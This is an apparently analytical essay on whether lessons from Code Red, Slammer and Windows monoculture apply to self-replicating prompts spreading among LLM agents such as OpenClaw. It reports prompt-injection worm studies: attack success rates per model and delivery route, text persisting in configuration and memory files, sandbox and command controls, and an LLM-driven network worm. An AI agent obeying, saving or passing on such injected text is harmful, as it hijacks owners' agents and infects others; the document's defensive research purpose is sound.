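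Wang and Saxena give the example of a fabricated court citation that later lawyers repeat in good faith. Finding and isolating infected agents would not stop this spread, because the people and agents who repeat the mistake are not infected. They recommend checks on the channel, such as verifying citations or pausing trading.

Readers' choices mattered to older outbreaks too. Melissa and Love Letter needed people to open an attachment, although a program did the copying after that. The Good Times hoax of 1994, an email warning of a virus that did not exist, spread without a program because people who believed it forwarded it to everyone they knew.

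## Does the monoculture lesson hold for agents built on the same model?

If an agent's contacts all run the same language model, a contagious text that works on one may well work on the rest. Security researchers had a similar worry about Windows in the early 2000s and argued about it for years.

### One system, one flaw

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), published eight months after Slammer, made the best-known case against the Windows monoculture. It starts from market share: Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Computers running the same software have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one can spread from machine to machine until it has reached most of them, which the report calls cascade failure. The losses happen all at once, and spare machines with the same software don't help because the worm can infect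 them too.

The argument is more about how losses cluster than about their average size. Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance per year of being hit by a worm that disables every machine running it. A country with only one system has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it splits its machines equally between two systems with unrelated flaws, it has a 1% chance of losing everything and an 18% chance of losing half. The average loss is 10% of the machines in both cases.

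Geer and colleagues also estimated, from the size of Microsoft's code, that its operating systems would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing ones. This is a rough guess because it assumes that flaws increase with the square of code size. The monoculture argument doesn't depend on it, because one serious flaw in a dominant system is enough for a worm to spread widely.

The report proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a government or a critical industry. The trade association that published the report had already criticised Microsoft during the American antitrust case. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

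### What a 50% limit would achieve

Geer and colleagues wrote that the limit "would moot monoculture risk". That seems wrong under the equations for random scanning, in which halving the vulnerable population *N* only halves the compromise rate *K*. The table shows how long a worm starting from one machine would take to infect 99% of the vulnerable population if nobody repaired anything and the network never became congested.

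| | Vulnerable machines | *K* | Time to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 359,000 | 1.8 per hour | 9.7 hours |
| Code Red, half as many | 180,000 | 0.9 per hour | 18.5 hours |
| Slammer | 75,000 | 4.2 per minute | 3.8 minutes |
| Slammer, half as many | 37,500 | 2.1 per minute | 7.2 minutes |

Halving the vulnerable population roughly doubles the time to saturation and halves the number of victims. Both effects help, but the worm still reaches nearly every machine it can infect. Against Slammer, halving that population would have given defenders less than four extra minutes.

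The limit is more useful when machines recover during the outbreak. Halving *K* also halves the reproduction number *R*, so a worm whose *R* was 1.5 would have an *R* of 0.75 and die out. Zou and colleagues' model of Code Red had an initial *R* of 16, and halving that to 8 would have made little difference to whether the worm spread.

Agents that ignore a contagious text protect others in the same way that immune machines do. If a text has an *R* of 3 when all of an agent's contacts run a susceptible model, the outbreak would die out only if at least two-thirds of those contacts ran a model that ignores the text instead. This assumes that the two kinds of agent mix evenly. If agents on the susceptible model mostly write to each other, agents on other models do little to protect them.

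### Why one of the critics of monoculture changed his emphasis

Bruce Schneier co-wrote the report. Seven years later, in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still called monocultures dangerous but found three flaws in the argument.

Computers with the same operating system differ in other ways, such as their firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. Schneier gives the example of the Storm worm, which infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) made the same point earlier about Blaster, a Windows worm from that summer, which did little harm to organisations that had installed the patch or put firewalls on individual machines.

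These differences reduce the number of vulnerable machines, but Slammer spread across the internet in minutes with only about 75,000 to infect. This also counts against the 50% limit, because software with a far smaller share than Windows can support a fast worm.

Schneier's second objection was cost. A company that runs two systems needs more expertise, although not twice as much, and two systems set up by people who know neither very well may be less secure than one set up by experts. He quoted Mark Twain's advice to put all your eggs in one basket and guard it.

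He also doubted that two or three operating systems provide much diversity. A potato crop in the Andes might include hundreds of varieties, but a company might have only two operating systems, and an attacker who can break either may be able to get into its network. Computers that communicate also have to share protocols and file formats, so a flaw in one of those can affect machines that otherwise have little in common.

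### Three kinds of attack

In October 2007, the Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider held a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. The resulting report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks by the kind of mistake they exploit.

Uniformity helps against configuration attacks, which exploit mistakes in how somebody set up a machine, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and use it everywhere. But it makes technology attacks, which exploit mistakes in the software itself, worse, as Geer and his co-authors had argued.

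In a trust attack, an intruder uses one compromised machine to get into others that trust it. Diversity can make such attacks easier, since the intruder can start with whichever machine has the flaw that is easiest to exploit. In the earlier example of two operating systems, if an attacker who breaks one can then take over the machines running the other, the chance of losing everything rises to 19%, compared with 10% for a single system.

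The workshop's advice was to adopt the uniform desktop and add artificial diversity. This means automatically altering each machine's copy of a program, for example by moving its data to random places in memory, so that every copy does the same job but an attack written for one fails on another. Microsoft was adding a version of this to Windows Vista, and Geer told eWeek that the move gave him a sense of "total vindication". *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity was a very sensible defence.

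Their case for uniformity rests on the belief that configuration attacks were the most common kind, but the workshop had no data on this. Schneider also notes that artificial diversity works only some of the time, often turns a break-in into a crash, and cannot stop attacks that exploit what an interface is designed to do.

That last limit matters most for language-model agents. Rearranging a program's memory defeats an attack that depends on exact memory locations, but a self-replicating prompt depends on the meaning of its words. An agent that can still understand ordinary messages after a change will probably still understand the prompt. English therefore works among agents much as a shared protocol does among computers, and almost every model can read it.

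### What agents have in common

The base model is the most obvious thing agents share, but OpenClaw users can choose among many models. Four of the five models in *AgentWorm* regularly ranked among the ten most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Together, those four processed more than three trillion tokens a month. This is weak evidence that OpenClaw's users are less concentrated on one model than desktop users were on Windows, because the study doesn't give each model's share and OpenRouter's ranking doesn't count people who buy access directly from a model's developer.

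The harness is more uniform, since every OpenClaw agent loads its configuration files in the same way. Default settings add to this uniformity. *AgentWorm* reports an April 2026 search of the code-hosting site GitHub for OpenClaw configuration files. Of the 82 that could be analysed, three restricted which commands the agent could run. None turned on the sandbox, which confines an agent's actions to a temporary copy of its files and stopped the worm in the paper's tests.

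People who publish their settings may not be typical, and some of the files were templates. But none of the 50 files from backups or active deployments used either protection. If those 50 were a random sample, probably fewer than about 7% of all users would have a sandbox. Schneier's point that identical software can sit behind different defences is therefore less reassuring here than it was for Windows.

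Agents also share a source of add-ons. OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, lets anyone publish an add-on after an automatic malware scan, without a mandatory review. A single malicious add-on could reach agents that run different models and belong to people who have never exchanged a message. But a marketplace is also a single place that somebody could guard against malicious add-ons.

### Do different models fall for the same text?

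*AgentWorm* used fixed templates against all five models, so its results give some idea of how well one attack transfers between them. The table shows the share of trials in which the attack fully succeeded, broken down by how the text reached the agent.

| Model | Link to a web page | Add-on | Direct message | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
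| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

No model was immune, which is an important difference from the classic worms. The Morris worm could affect only the two families of computer it was written for, whereas the attack succeeded two times in five on even the most resistant model. Add-ons came close to exploiting a true monoculture, with success rates on four of the five models within four percentage points of each other.

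GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super had very similar patterns of resistance in *AgentWorm*'s tests, although the paper describes them as distinct, with Nemotron's spread more evenly. Across the nine combinations of delivery route and payload, the attack success rates against the two models have a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together. The correlation is still 0.95 without the add-ons, which both models accepted readily. NVIDIA trained Nemotron separately from GLM-5, so separate safety training did not produce different weaknesses in this case.

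Attack success rates on Minimax-M2.5 have little correlation with those on the other four models. When the text arrived through a link and carried the payload that wastes computing resources, the attack succeeded 42% of the time on Minimax and 88% on DeepSeek, although Minimax was more compliant overall. These correlations rest on only nine combinations with 50 trials each. They show that models tend to resist the same kinds of attack, but not whether they fall for the same individual texts.

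The five models also include none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Papadopoulos and colleagues found a wider gap between these companies' models. The idea about AI supremacy spread among Gemini agents but not among GPT-5.4 or Claude agents. Morris II worked with both Gemini and Claude models in 2024, but developers have since replaced those models, so its success is weak evidence of how well a text would transfer now.

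When models differ in resistance but none is immune, a mix of models can spread a worm more readily than a single, more resistant model. In the *AgentWorm* trials, an average of 73% of agents across the five models passed the text on, compared with 55% of those running Kimi-K2.5. A population split equally among the five would therefore spread this text more readily than one running only Kimi-K2.5.

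If every agent runs the most resistant model, Kimi-K2.5, somebody may eventually find a text that it nearly always follows, and then every agent is exposed at once. This is the risk that worried Geer. An attacker can also prepare for a single model by testing texts on their own copy of it until one works. The mixed population is less resistant to the average text, but there is a smaller chance that one text infects almost every agent.

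### Moving to a second framework

*AgentWorm* also tests its attack on Hermes Agent, a separate framework from Nous Research. Hermes can run the same models and install add-ons from ClawHub, but it scans add-ons for suspicious commands when a user installs them and loads an add-on's full instructions only when the agent needs them.

These two differences stopped the original attack. The scanner blocked all three original payloads every time, and the OpenClaw method did not work unchanged because Hermes does not load add-on instructions at startup. After the researchers adapted the attack to Hermes, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for add-ons on OpenClaw. Both figures are for Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant model.

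*AgentWorm* concludes that the weakness lies in a design that many frameworks share. The result supports this, because the part of the attack that persuades the agent needed little change between frameworks. But a worm spreading among OpenClaw agents would not have spread to Hermes agents unless its author had prepared it for both. In this respect, the second framework provided the kind of software diversity that limited classic worms, even though the agents used the same model.

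The chain that crossed between frameworks in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* needed no such adaptation, perhaps because its text travelled through a messaging channel and did not have to pass an add-on scanner. A framework's defences may cover one route and not another, so the same two frameworks could be effectively separate populations for a worm that spreads through add-ons but a single population for one that spreads through messages.

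### The same model with different instructions

Two servers running the same unpatched version of SQL Server had exactly the same flaw. A firewall might keep Slammer's packet from reaching one of them, but any packet that got through would have the same effect on both. Unlike a firewall, an agent's instructions can change how it responds to a message that has already reached it, because the model reads the instructions and the message together.

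*AgentWorm* tested how much difference this makes by giving agents three sets of security instructions, taken from what OpenClaw users had published. It tried each set 60 times, spread over four models.

| Instructions | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| No added security instructions | 65% |
| General caution | 55% |
| Also treat outside content as data | 53% |
| Also never change configuration files at an outsider's request | 37% |

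Only the last set of security instructions had an effect too large to attribute to chance. The second and third rows of the table differ by a single trial. *AgentWorm* also offers an explanation for why add-ons succeeded more often with the second set than with the first, but the rise, from 13 of 20 trials to 15, is small enough to be due to chance.

Agents with the same model therefore share a tendency, and their instructions can make it weaker or stronger. The effect of instructions may also depend on the text being spread. A short warning almost always stopped the persuasive ideas in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, whereas AgentWorm still succeeded more than a third of the time against the most specific instructions. An attacker who has practised on the same model still doesn't know what instructions a particular agent's owner has written, so success is less certain than it was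 for Slammer.

*AgentWorm* examined 393 templates that OpenClaw users had shared for describing an agent's personality and rules, and found that 55% contained no security instructions. Almost none included an instruction for the agent to protect its own configuration. People who copy these templates get agents that differ in tone or job but have much the same weakness.

Tools make a clearer difference. An agent that can't write anywhere other agents read can't pass a text on, whatever its model does. Counting the agents that run a particular model therefore overestimates the vulnerable population.

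### A worm that chooses its attack for each machine

Geer's remedy depends on a worm carrying a fixed set of attacks, so that machines with different flaws are safe from it. Nimda had already weakened this protection by exploiting several flaws. The Toronto worm of June 2026 weakens it further, because it uses a language model to work out an attack for each machine it encounters.

Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines ran several versions of Linux and Windows and represented servers, office computers and household or industrial devices. On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% seems to come from dividing by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the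 worm identified. The paper's figure of 61.8% for machines that received a copy is correct.

The test was favourable to the worm in several ways, most of which Guan and colleagues acknowledge:

- Every machine had at least one flaw that the researchers had planted.
- No machine ran antivirus software or any other active defence.
- Every machine could reach every other, whereas companies often divide their networks.
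- A shared pool of processors ran the language model for all copies, so the worm may have spread faster than it would have on captured hardware alone.

The experiment therefore shows that different flaws on different machines did not stop this worm. It cannot show how far the worm would get in an ordinary company, where many machines might have no flaw it could use. Outsiders also cannot easily check the result yet. The paper was still under peer review when the researchers released it, and they withheld much of the design for safety reasons.

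Even under these conditions, diversity slowed the worm. It took about five days to reach half the network, because the model had to analyze each target and often failed. Only 44% of attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, although other copies could try again later. The number of infected machines at first grew linearly rather than exponentially. A random-scanning worm with one attack that worked everywhere would not need to analyze each target, so a mixed network still gives defenders more time than a uniform one.

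The Toronto worm attacks computers through software flaws and bad settings, so its success rate doesn't apply to contagious text. The idea of adapting to each target does carry over, because an infected agent already has a language model that can rewrite a message for a particular reader. In *AgentWorm*, rewording the message and retrying after a refusal raised the success rate by 24 percentage points on DeepSeek-V3.2 but by only 8 on GLM-5.

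*AgentWorm* attributes DeepSeek's increase with retries mainly to repetition, since a model that refuses once may agree the next time. The increase therefore does not show that the agents had learned what would persuade each model. A text that adapted well enough to overcome differences between models would also have to keep its copying instructions intact through each rewrite, and direct messages in the same study often lost theirs.

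## Does the patching lesson hold when the flaw is following instructions?

Code Red, SQL Slammer and the Witty worm of 2004 all exploited flaws that the software's makers had already patched. They spread because many people had not installed the patches. Agents' owners may be just as slow to install them, and prompt injection probably has no complete fix.

### Patches that came before the worms

| Worm | Flaw made public | Patch available | Worm released | Days from patch to worm | Machines infected |
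|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 18 June 2001 | 12 July 2001 (faster version 19 July) | 24 (31) | 359,000 |
| Slammer | July 2002 | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 | At least 75,000 |
| Witty | 18 March 2004 | 18 March 2004 | 19 March 2004 | 1 | About 12,000 |

Moore and his co-authors date the Code Red patch to 26 June, but Microsoft (2001) dated the bulletin offering the patch 18 June, and the bulletin's revision history lists no changes between then and August. Microsoft (2002) dates the Slammer patch to 24 July 2002. The table can't show how many machines the patches protected, because nobody counted the servers that were patched in time.

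Later changes to a system could also undo some repairs. Administrators could protect a web server from Code Red without the patch by removing the settings that passed certain requests to the faulty component, but Windows restored those settings whenever somebody added or removed a system component. Some SQL Server administrators needed a further fix for an unrelated problem. According to Microsoft, if they installed it after the security patch, it would overwrite the repaired files unless they answered "No" to an on-screen question. Redmond Channel Partner's *SQL Slammer Hits Web Hard* (2003) lists two later updates that also protected against Slammer, but Microsoft released the second only eight days before the worm appeared.

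The Witty worm left users almost no time to install a patch. Internet Security Systems announced a flaw in its firewall products and released repaired versions on 18 March 2004, and the worm began exploiting the flaw the next evening. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, counted 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far too many for one copy to have found by random scanning. Whoever released the worm must have had a list of targets or already controlled those machines. Witty infected most of the vulnerable machines within 45 minutes and gradually overwrote their disks. Within twelve hours, half of the infected machines had stopped sending packets, mainly because the worm had crashed them.

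Witty's victims had chosen to run security software, so carelessness is a poor explanation for their infections. Shannon and Moore concluded that the patch model "has failed spectacularly". Witty is good evidence that patching fails when users must read an announcement and install the patch themselves, but it is weaker evidence against automatic updates, which don't depend on users seeing the announcement that day.

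### How many servers had people repaired by August 2001?

Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July 2001, but it survived on machines with inaccurate clocks and started again on 1 August. It attacked the same flaw, but by then people had had time to install the patch.

*K* is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so its fall from 1.8 per hour in July to about 0.7 in August suggests that this number had dropped by about 61%. Staniford and colleagues wrote that owners had fixed "slightly more than half" of the systems in the 11 days between the outbreaks, which is less than their own values of *K* suggest.

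A direct survey found far fewer repairs. Every day from 24 July to 28 August, Moore and colleagues chose 10,000 of the addresses infected on 19 July and tested whether the server there still had the flaw. Just before the worm returned, 32% had the patch. The share had been rising by about 1.5 percentage points a day, which implies that owners patched a little over 20% of the machines in the five days before the survey began, then slowed down. One of the researchers, k claffy (2001), called the patching rate "as slow as we feared" in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, an email to network operators on 30 July.

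| Evidence | Apparent fall in vulnerable machines |
|---|---|
| *K* fell from 1.8 to 0.7 | 61% |
| Survey of infected addresses before 1 August | 32% |
| Addresses infected in a day fell from 359,000 to 275,000 | 23% |

These measures differ partly because they count different things. The survey could miss servers that their owners had switched off or that internet providers had blocked, because those servers would not answer. The August count could include machines that the worm had not reached in July.

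The change in *K* may also overstate how much patching took place. In July, the worm grew fastest during the American morning. In August it restarted at midnight UTC, so much of its growth took place while American offices were closed. Many of the vulnerable machines seem to have been office computers, and a computer that is switched off lowers *K* just as a patched one does. The survey, which is the most direct evidence of patching, suggests that owners had patched about a third of the machines.

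News coverage had predicted the worm's return, but the patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm began spreading again. By 14 August, owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in Britain and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Moore and colleagues blame poor communication with non-English-speaking countries. Language can't be the whole explanation, because the share was 37% in English-speaking Australia, compared with 56% in Germany.

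Enough machines stayed unpatched for Code Red to return every month. Staniford and colleagues observed that the worm grew stronger each time, but they could not explain why. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory recorded attacks from about 20,000 machines that each used two different worms, and from 1,000 that used all three of Code Red, Code Red II and Nimda. Many owners had evidently not secured their machines even after an infection.

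Partial patching slows a fast worm but doesn't stop it. In Zou and colleagues' model of Code Red, the initial reproduction number *R* was 16, so the outbreak would have died out only if people had patched about 94% of vulnerable machines in advance.

### Who can repair an agent?

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can change the model for every agent that uses it, without the agents' owners doing anything. Microsoft could not do this for its customers' web servers in 2001. The company can also filter out a known contagious text before the model reads it, much as administrators blocked Slammer's port.

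However, a company that repairs its model protects only its own customers, and OpenClaw users choose among models from many companies. Developers who have tied an agent to a dated version of the model may keep that version's weaknesses until the company withdraws it. A change to the model also affects every ordinary task that agents use it for, so the company has to test the change before release. No real outbreak has yet shown how quickly a company would test and release a repair.

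People who run agent software on their own machines have to install updates themselves, as server administrators did in 2001. On 29 January 2026, the OpenClaw project released a version that fixed three serious flaws. One let an attacker take control of an agent after its owner clicked a malicious link. As with Slammer, the patch came before the public announcement, which the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates to 3 February.

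The security vendor SecurityScorecard then searched the internet and found 40,214 OpenClaw installations whose control panels outsiders could reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Techzine reports that most were running older versions, and a summary on HEAL Security gives the share as 78%. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the findings on 9 February, eleven days after the release. At most about 22% therefore had the patch by then, compared with 32% of Code Red's victims after a similar time.

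The comparison is rough. Owners of servers hit by Code Red had a stronger reason to act because they had already been attacked. OpenClaw's default settings exposed the control panel to the internet, so the search mostly found owners who had kept those defaults. SecurityScorecard also rated only 63% of installations as exploitable, although every version before the January release contained the flaw. The 78% is therefore uncertain, but these figures give no reason to think that agents' owners install updates faster than server administrators did.

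The OpenClaw flaws were also ordinary software mistakes. The search shows how slowly owners update, but installing the update would not have made any model ignore a stranger's instructions.

Models with published weights are the hardest to repair. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them, and the developer cannot recall or change those copies. For example, DeepSeek and NVIDIA publish weights for models that *AgentWorm* tested. Either company can release a more resistant model, but owners would have to replace the whole model, whereas Microsoft's patch changed only one component of the server. An owner whose agent works well therefore has a reason to keep the old model. Agents that reach the same model through a hosting service are easier to repair, because the service can switch them all to a newer one.

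### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

The Code Red patch blocked the attack every time without changing how the server delivered web pages. Nobody has found an equivalent fix for language models, because they receive instructions and data in a single sequence.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made this argument in December 2025. It compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects ordinary text, such as a name on a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Language models don't separate instructions from other text in this way, so the Centre warned that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely, and advised designing systems to limit the damage. OpenAI has also accepted that the problem may never be fully solved.

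Labelling every piece of text with its source would not be enough to decide which instructions an agent should follow, because that also depends on what its user wanted. Users often want an agent to act on what strangers have written, for instance by following the setup instructions for an add-on or doing what a customer asks in an email. A model that ignored all outside instructions would be safe from self-replicating prompts but could not do these jobs.

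Written rules have the same weakness as the model that reads them. *AgentWorm* reports that 37% of attacks succeeded even against its strictest set of rules. In the failures examined, the rules and the injected text were usually in the same file. The model gave both equal authority and followed the injected text because that text set out concrete, numbered steps.

However, a partial fix can stop an epidemic if it brings *R* below 1, and training a model to resist injections lowers the adoption probability *p*. If each infected agent exposes five others and copies the text perfectly, the outbreak dies out once *p* is below 20%. Under the strictest written rules in *AgentWorm*, *p* was 37%, which would put *R* at about 1.9. But in the benchmark that Wang and Saxena used, injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 only 10.7% of the time, which would put *R* at about 0.5.

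A low *p* offers less certainty than a patch, because an attacker can keep looking for a text that works better. The tuned attacks in the same benchmark succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4. By contrast, rewording a request does not help an attacker once the server checks the request's length. Training is therefore better at slowing contagion than at ruling it out.

### Controls outside the model

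Software around the model can block an action regardless of the model's output. *AgentWorm* tested two such controls that OpenClaw already includes, using four models. One restricts which commands an agent can run. The researchers either allowed only six commands, all for reading information, or disabled commands altogether. The other control is the sandbox, which discards any changes the agent makes to its files.

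| Share of trials in which the agent | No controls | Restricted commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved the text | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Ran the payload | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed the text on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands prevented the payload from doing harm but barely affected the spread of the text. OpenClaw agents can edit files without running a command, so they still saved the text and sent it to others. *AgentWorm* counts an attack as successful only if the payload runs, so no attack succeeded under this control. But the text would still have an *R* of about 3.5 if each agent had five contacts.

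The sandbox stopped the worm because it had to save itself in the agent's configuration to spread. A text that only has to persuade an agent to include it in the next reply does not need to save anything, and the text in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* still spread when agents could not write files. The sandbox is a good defence against worms like AgentWorm, but it would probably not stop one like Morris II.

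A sandbox can also have flaws. One of the three flaws that OpenClaw repaired in January 2026 let an agent escape the sandbox.

Few owners seem to use these controls. None of the 50 backup or active configurations in *AgentWorm* had either control switched on. Of the 36 backup files, 29 required a login to reach the agent, but a login does not stop a worm that arrives in a message the agent is supposed to read.

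Some owners had practical reasons to avoid the controls. One reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and switched to a weaker setting. Another found that permanently approving one harmless command also let the agent use a general command interpreter, which can run almost anything.

This resembles 2001, when a remedy was available but many people had not applied it. *AgentWorm* recommends turning the sandbox on by default. Defaults also mattered for Code Red, because Windows 2000 Server installed the vulnerable web server unless the administrator chose otherwise. A safer default would protect new users at once, but existing owners would still have to install the update. Those whose agents need to make lasting changes to files might then turn the sandbox off.

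### Text that survives the repair

Patching a web server did not close the back door that Code Red II had left on it, so Nimda could still get in that way.

Text that an agent has saved causes a similar problem. If a company trains its model to distrust messages from strangers, an infected agent may still obey a copy of the worm's message in its own configuration file. The harness loads that file as the owner's instructions, so the model is unlikely to treat the text as a stranger's. The company can change the model but usually not the files on the owner's machine. Restoring a backup made after the infection would also restore the text.

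An owner may have to check several places to find the saved text. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* searched the code of three agent frameworks for places where an agent can store text that the model will read later. It found 31, between 8 and 12 in each framework, including memory files, task lists and descriptions of the agent's identity. An owner who cleared only the agent's memory could miss a copy in its task list, which some agents read every time they wake to check for work.

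Removing the text from an agent without making the agent more resistant leaves it open to reinfection. *AgentWorm* modelled agents with five contacts each and assumed that owners cleaned half the infected agents in every round of messages. In the long run, between 37% and 58% of agents were still infected, depending on the language model they ran, because a cleaned agent could catch the text again at once.

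Repairing the model and cleaning the agent's files work much better together. Suppose an infected agent exposes five others a day and 40% of them become infectious. Each infected agent then causes two new infections a day, so owners would have to clean agents in less than half a day on average to bring *R* below 1. If a repair lowers the 40% to 4%, each infected agent causes only 0.2 new infections a day. The outbreak still grows by about 20% a day if nobody removes the saved text, but it dies out if owners remove it after four days on average, because *R* is then 0.8.

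*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes a defence that does not rely on owners finding the text. The harness tracks which files may contain outside text and prevents an agent from rereading them while it can take risky actions. It also locks configuration files and checks what enters trusted memory. After an agent reads anything from outside, it cannot take risky actions, such as messaging other agents or saving to files that it will reread, until something other than the model clears it.

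The paper proves that no worm can keep spreading through saved files under these rules, provided that the harness catches every such reading and treats everything the agent writes afterwards as suspect. In tests on one framework, the defence blocked all of the researchers' own attacks, and they write that ordinary work continued. But answering an email means sending a message after reading outside text, which the rules forbid until something clears the agent. An email assistant's usefulness under this defence therefore depends on how easily it can get that clearance, which an attacker would also try to get.

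## Could contagion among agents saturate in minutes, and could anyone respond in time?

A self-replicating prompt could reach most of its potential victims within minutes if agents read and answered every message as it arrived. But many agents check for messages on a timer. At the default intervals in 2026 agent software, an outbreak would probably take half a day or longer, which would give people some time to respond.

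### How often agents read

OpenClaw regularly wakes an agent to check whether anything needs its attention. According to the *Heartbeat* page of its documentation, the default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. Owners can change the interval. An incoming chat message starts a turn without waiting for the timer.

Moltbook at first told agents to check in every four hours or more, according to instructions Willison quoted on 30 January 2026. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of the instructions and found that the site shortened this interval to 30 minutes on 5 February. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own OpenClaw agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes.

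A check-in can bring back a text the agent has saved, but the text spreads only if the agent writes somewhere other agents read. By October 2026, OpenClaw sent the results of scheduled turns to the agent's owner by default, not to groups, although owners could change this.

Comments on Moltbook often arrive much sooner than the check-in intervals suggest. Among posts that received any comment, half had their first within 55 seconds and a tenth within 6 seconds. One reason may be that agents check at different times. If 15,000 agents each check once every four hours, one of them checks about every second on average. The time to the first comment therefore shows how soon the earliest of thousands of agents reaches a post, and is a poor estimate of how soon a typical agent does.

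Some accounts also post very quickly. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent called eudaemon_0 that made 6,224 comments in eleven days, almost half of them within five seconds of the previous one. Two comments of more than 700 characters came less than a millisecond apart. Software can do this by preparing comments in batches, but an account that posts without reading can't be infected by other accounts' posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that comments shared only 3.2% of their vocabulary with the posts they answered, and elsewhere put the overlap at 0.69%. Both figures are rough measures, since a short comment can't repeat much of a long post, but they suggest that many commenters paid little attention to the posts.

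Contagion also depends on how many agents read each post. The Moltbook studies count comments, not readers. About 60% of posts received no comments, and the typical thread with comments had two commenters. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers eight months, about 0.5% of posts received roughly 62% of all comments. An average of ten readers per post could mean that most posts have almost no readers and a few have thousands. An outbreak might depend on whether an infected agent posted in a busy thread.

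Cost discourages very frequent checks. An agent that wakes every minute runs its model 1,440 times a day, compared with 48 at OpenClaw's default, and its owner pays for each run even when there is nothing to do. An agent that wakes only when a message arrives avoids this cost and can still answer quickly.

### An illustration of the speed

Suppose an infected agent exposes *m* new readers in each check-in cycle of length *t*. With an adoption probability of *p* and perfect copying, the compromise rate is

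*K* = *mp*/*t*.

The table below assumes ten readers per cycle and a *p* of 0.05, so each infected agent infects one other every two cycles. The last column gives the time for one infected agent to lead to the infection of 90% of 10,000 vulnerable agents, if all agents are equally likely to reach each other and none recovers. The rows for the old worms use each worm's own vulnerable population and ignore congestion.

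| | *K* | Doubling time | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that check every 4 hours | 0.125 per hour | 5.5 hours | 3.8 days |
| Agents that check every 30 minutes | 1 per hour | 42 minutes | 11 hours |
| Agents that check every minute | 0.5 per minute | 1.4 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Code Red | 1.8 per hour | 23 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| Slammer | 4.2 per minute | 9.9 seconds | 3.2 minutes |

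With these inputs, agents on a 30-minute timer would spread a text more slowly than Code Red spread. Agents that checked every minute would spread it about 17 times as fast as Code Red, but only about one-eighth as fast as Slammer.

In the agent rows, only the four-hour and 30-minute intervals come from documents. The ten readers and the 5% are guesses, and doubling either would halve all the times. The population of 10,000 is below the number of agents active daily on Moltbook, which passed 15,000 in early February, but nobody knows how many of those were vulnerable. Assuming ten new readers every cycle overstates how fast the worm would spread, because agents often write to the same contacts.

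The formula also assumes that agents check at scattered times. If they all checked at the same moment on a four-hour timer, the number infected would grow by half each cycle and double in 6.8 hours instead of 5.5. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found at most weak signs of a shared four-hour rhythm in Moltbook's first week, so scattered checks are the better assumption there.

If agents recover, the outbreak grows only when an infected agent stays infectious for more than two cycles on average. Two cycles last eight hours if agents check every four hours, but two minutes if they check every minute.

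An outbreak as fast as Slammer is theoretically possible. If each cycle took six seconds, as the fastest tenth of first comments on Moltbook did, the number of infected agents would double every 8.3 seconds. But each infected agent would have to find ten new readers every six seconds, and those readers would have to process the text immediately. The Moltbook studies don't show agents doing this.

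### Which old brakes return

Code Red spent most of its time waiting for replies, and some defenders made it wait longer. A program called LaBrea answered probes to unused addresses and held the connections open, which tied up the parts of the worm that had sent the probes. Moore, Shannon and colleagues point out in *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study of worm containment, that a worm could easily avoid this delay by not waiting for replies. A self-replicating prompt that fits in one message doesn't have to wait either. A worm like AgentWorm, which may need several turns of conversation to persuade its victim, would be easier to delay.

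Posts on Moltbook compete for readers, much as Slammer's copies competed for network capacity. After the site shortened the check-in interval from four hours to 30 minutes, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to posts increasing faster than the agents' comments. In the formula, *m* would then fall as *t* gets shorter. If readers per post fell as much as the share of posts with comments, *K* would rise less than threefold when agents checked eight times as often. The comparison is loose because bulk posting also began within the following week and may have caused much of the fall.

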